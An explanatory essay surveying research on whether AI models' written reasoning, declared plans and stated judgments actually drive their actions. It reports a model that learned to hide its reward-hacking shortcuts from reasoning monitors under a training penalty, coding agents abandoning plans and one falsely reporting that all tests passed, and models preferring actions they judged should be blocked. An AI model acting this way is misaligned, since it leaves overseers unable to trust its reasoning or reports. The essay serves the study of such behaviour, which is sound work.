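Editing a model's written reasoning affects one decision, but a penalty during training changes how the model behaves from then on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

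Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the same shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in shortcut-related words may therefore reflect briefer mentions.

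The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. Google compared it with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was hidden, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. The model therefore probably stopped mentioning shortcuts because of the penalty, not because it grew used to the tasks.

Before the penalty took effect, the model's mentions of shortcuts were useful evidence of what it was doing:

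mention ← tendency to take shortcuts → shortcut

The penalty weakened the left arrow but not the right one. The model still took shortcuts, so it can't have needed to mention them in order to take them. Training may have changed other things too, including which shortcuts the model took, and an unmentioned shortcut may still have depended on other parts of the written reasoning. By the end of the run, finding no mention of a shortcut in the reasoning was weaker evidence than before that the model hadn't taken one. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

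## Language model agents that declare a plan

A sentence in a model's written reasoning often concerns only its next move, but an agent with a longer task may announce a dozen steps before it takes the first, and much can happen before it reaches the later ones. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to such plans and whether making them helps.

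They used three models and four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. ALFWorld consists of household chores in a simulated home described in text, SWE-bench Verified of real software bugs to fix, and Mind2Web and WebArena of tasks on websites. An agent that plans first declares one of four modes:

- *predefined*: write out all the steps and follow them without changes;
- *sequential*: take a step, look at the result and revise the remaining steps if necessary;
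- *hierarchical*: divide the task into subgoals and delegate them;
- *search*: write several rival plans, try each from a fresh start and keep the best attempt.

Oota and colleagues compared three conditions. With no plan, the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. With a plan in context, the model declares a mode and writes a plan, which stays in the text it reads while it acts, but the same step-by-step loop controls the model's actions. With a routed declaration, a fixed router reads the declared mode and starts a control program written for that mode. In this third condition, the model can't declare a hierarchical plan and then act one step at a time, because the program does the delegating.

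### How often agents kept the declared order

An automatic checker tested whether agents with a plan in context took every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
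| Mind2Web (web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| WebArena (web) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to the order of 39.2 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 10.0 per cent of those with eight to ten, and 5.9 per cent of longer ones. This could happen even if a long plan influences each step as much as a short one does. An agent that carried out each step in its proper place with probability 0.8 would keep to 41 per cent of four-step plans but only 17 per cent of eight-step plans.

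The fall was much steeper on ALFWorld, where Gemma-4-26B kept to 49.6 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 4.8 per cent of those with six or seven. But its longer plans were mostly hierarchical (hierarchical plans averaged 10.0 steps and sequential plans 4.3), so the figures can't separate the effect of length from the effect of planning mode.

The pass rates are also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs had an agreement of only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the checker agreed with them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). The standard is also harsh on sequential plans, because an agent that declares one has said it will revise its steps as it learns more, yet it fails the check if it drops a step.

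Departures from a plan are also common in ordinary use. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed sessions in which developers gave work to coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of the stated steps. The true figure may be higher, because the comparison used only six broad types of action. An agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would count as having followed its plan.

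An agent's final report is a poor guide to whether it kept to its plan, though it is probably what a developer would check. Reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and in one session the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the record of its actions. Their measure partly guarantees this result, which limits the comparison with people who explain choices they never made. If every planned step appears in the record in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the record. The report can therefore resemble the plan more closely than the record only when the agent strays.

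### Whether the plan caused the steps

In one household run, the agent declared that it would go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It then did these things in that order. But anyone who had to put a clean mug in a coffee machine would do much the same, with or without a plan. The task may have produced both the plan and the actions:

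plan ← task → actions

A plan can influence a run even if the agent doesn't follow it fully, for example by sending the agent to the right room before the agent changes course. The share of runs that kept the declared order therefore doesn't measure how often the plan had an effect.

Adding a plan to the context made little difference to success. The model, tasks and available actions were the same as in the no-plan condition, and adding a plan raised or lowered the success rate by at most 0.044, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

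This doesn't settle whether the plan changed the steps, because an agent can succeed equally often by different routes. A better test would compare each no-plan run with the plan that the same model declared for the same task in the other condition. If no-plan runs matched those plans as often as the runs with plans did, having the plan would have made no difference to how often the agent took those steps in that order. Even then, the plan might have caused the steps in a particular run, even if the agent's usual habits would have produced the same steps without it.

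Changing the plan itself is more informative. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the instructions across 21,120 runs of coding agents. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and check the patch. One version contained no plan, and others removed, added or reordered steps.

Devstral-small, a model specialised for coding, followed the standard order very consistently, but most of its runs also did so without a plan. When instructed to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first. Its training seems to explain the order of its steps better than the plan does. In the maze, by contrast, Okcu and colleagues found that the model usually followed inserted text instead of making the move it already favoured.

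DeepSeek-R1 complied with the standard plan less than the other models did, but its success rate fell substantially when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. The model that complied most closely depended little on the plan. The researchers wrote the plans in these experiments, so the results show the effect of receiving a plan, not of declaring one. A model might treat its own plan differently from an instruction from its developers.

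A plan may also soon come to influence an agent mainly through the actions the agent has already taken. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan for a household task and then continue with the task. They replayed the same actions and observations without the planning exchange and compared the model's internal states in the two versions. The difference was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 just before the second, about a quarter as large.

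It would be a mistake to conclude that the plan had stopped mattering by the second action. The replay keeps the first action the same, and so removes any influence that travels through it:

plan → first action → later actions

If the agent went to the kitchen because of its plan, it is in the kitchen in both versions and no longer needs the plan to get there. The two versions also differ in length, which may account for some of the contrast. In a smaller test with another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over time instead of shrinking.

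### Making the declaration a cause

Routing removes much of this uncertainty by supplying a mechanism that anyone can inspect:

declared mode → router → control program → actions

Here the declaration is a cause by construction, because the mode the model declares, such as "search" or "sequential", determines which program runs. Oota and colleagues also ran every mode on every task regardless of what the model would have declared, which is equivalent to intervening on the router's input. On ALFWorld, the mode made a large difference to DeepSeek-V4's success rate, which was 0.556 with the predefined program, 0.633 with sequential, 0.840 with hierarchical and 0.918 with search.

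Oota and colleagues summarise the gain over a plan in context as a rise in success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks and from 0.36 to 0.44 on the coding tasks. But the higher figures come from imposing the best single mode on every task, without using the model's own declarations. The table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates, including those when the router followed the model's declarations.

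| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in context | Routed declaration | Best single mode imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.721 | 0.918 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.384 | 0.360 | 0.415 | 0.442 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.057 (search) |
| WebArena | 0.455 | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.580 (search) |

Routing the declaration raised success from 0.48 to 0.72 on ALFWorld and from 0.36 to about 0.42 on SWE-bench Verified, but slightly lowered it on WebArena. The gains aren't due to the declaration alone, because routing also replaces the program that controls the agent. On ALFWorld, even the worst of the four programs did better than a plan in context, so success would have improved somewhat whatever the model declared.

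The programs also use different amounts of computation. Search makes between three and four attempts at a typical task, each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best. To see how much the extra attempts contributed, Oota and colleagues gave the agent with no plan three attempts and the same judge. Its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.440 to 0.526, still far below search's 0.918. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the agent with no plan scored 0.410 with three attempts, slightly above search's 0.400.

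The models also did not choose their modes well. Oota and colleagues calculated each model's expected success if its declarations were shuffled among the tasks, which kept the frequency of each mode but removed any connection to the task. DeepSeek-V4's expected success on ALFWorld was 0.745 with shuffled declarations and 0.721 with its real ones. Although each declaration determined which program ran, no model did reliably better with its real declarations than with shuffled ones on any benchmark.

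The router also ensures only that the agent acts in the selected mode, not that it carries out every step it then writes. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which it completed about two. Hierarchical planning was still its most successful mode, so that success didn't come from completing every step.

A simpler case supports the idea that a declaration has more effect on an agent's actions when an outside program carries it out. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a checklist from which a fixed rule determined the right decision. In a fact-checking test, Qwen3-32B answered yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gave a verdict. Its verdict agreed with its own answers 85 per cent of the time, but after the researchers edited the answers, it agreed with the edited ones only 60 per cent of the time.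 Some of this drop may be reasonable, since the model could still read the claim and see that an edited answer was wrong. When the models passed their checklists to a tool that applied the rule for them, most of the inconsistency disappeared.

### Judging that an action should be blocked

Models also declare what they ought not to do. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models workplace scenarios in which an action was possible but broke a stated policy, such as one about who may receive certain data. They asked the models in one prompt whether to allow or block the action, and in a separate prompt to choose among several actions, including the prohibited one.

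In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked and yet preferred it. Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60. Chen and colleagues scored the options without carrying any out, so "preferred" means that the model gave the prohibited action a higher probability than the alternatives. The two questions came in separate prompts, so the model had not just written "BLOCK" when it chose. These cases show inconsistent answers to two questions, which is less striking than an agent announcing a prohibition and immediately breaking it.

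One explanation is that the model no longer represents the policy when it chooses an action. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to tell permitted from prohibited actions using the model's internal state during judgment, then applying it to the state during choice. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored up to 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. The information was still present during choice, but this didn't show whether the state behind the judgment affected the choice.

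Researchers tested whether changing a model's internal state just before it states a judgment affects its later choice of action. They used a text in which the judgment "BLOCK" was followed by a request for the final action. Just before the word "BLOCK", they pushed the model's internal state in a direction that made this judgment more likely. They kept the word the same in every version and measured whether the model's later preference moved away from the prohibited action. For comparison, they also pushed the state at the moment of choice in a direction known to affect actions.

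| Model | Shift in judgment towards "BLOCK" | Later shift away from the prohibited action | Shift from a push at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.173 | +0.000924 | +0.043519 |
| Gemma3-27B | +18.729 | −0.000065 | +0.211769 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | +6.033 | +0.001345 | +0.094425 |

Judgments and actions are measured on different scales, so the two right-hand columns are the ones to compare. In Qwen, the push before the judgment multiplied the odds of "BLOCK" over "ALLOW" by about 65, but it moved the later preference only about a fiftieth as far as the push at the moment of choice did. The push before the judgment did not have a reliably larger effect on the action than a random push of the same size in any of the models.

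Keeping the word fixed is what makes this result precise, and also what limits it. The state behind the judgment could affect the action directly or by way of the stated judgment:

state behind the judgment → "BLOCK" → action

state behind the judgment → action

The experiment blocks the upper route and finds little or no effect through the lower one. It doesn't show that the stated judgment has no effect. In another test, Chen and colleagues wrote the judgment into the prompt themselves. Changing it from "ALLOW" to "BLOCK" moved preferences away from the prohibited action by 0.132 in Qwen, 0.099 in Gemma and 0.152 in Mistral. These shifts are far larger than those from the state behind the judgment, though they may not be enough to change which action the model prefers.

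A further experiment on Mistral suggests that the two links can connect. Chen and colleagues replaced the model's state before the judgment with the state from a matching scenario with the opposite policy. In 10 of 120 replacements, the stated judgment changed, and the action preference moved by 0.135 in the corresponding direction. In the other 110, the preference hardly moved. Changing the state therefore affected the action preference mainly when it also changed the stated judgment. Ten cases from one model are weak evidence, but the result fits the example in which Ruth cycles because she has said she will.
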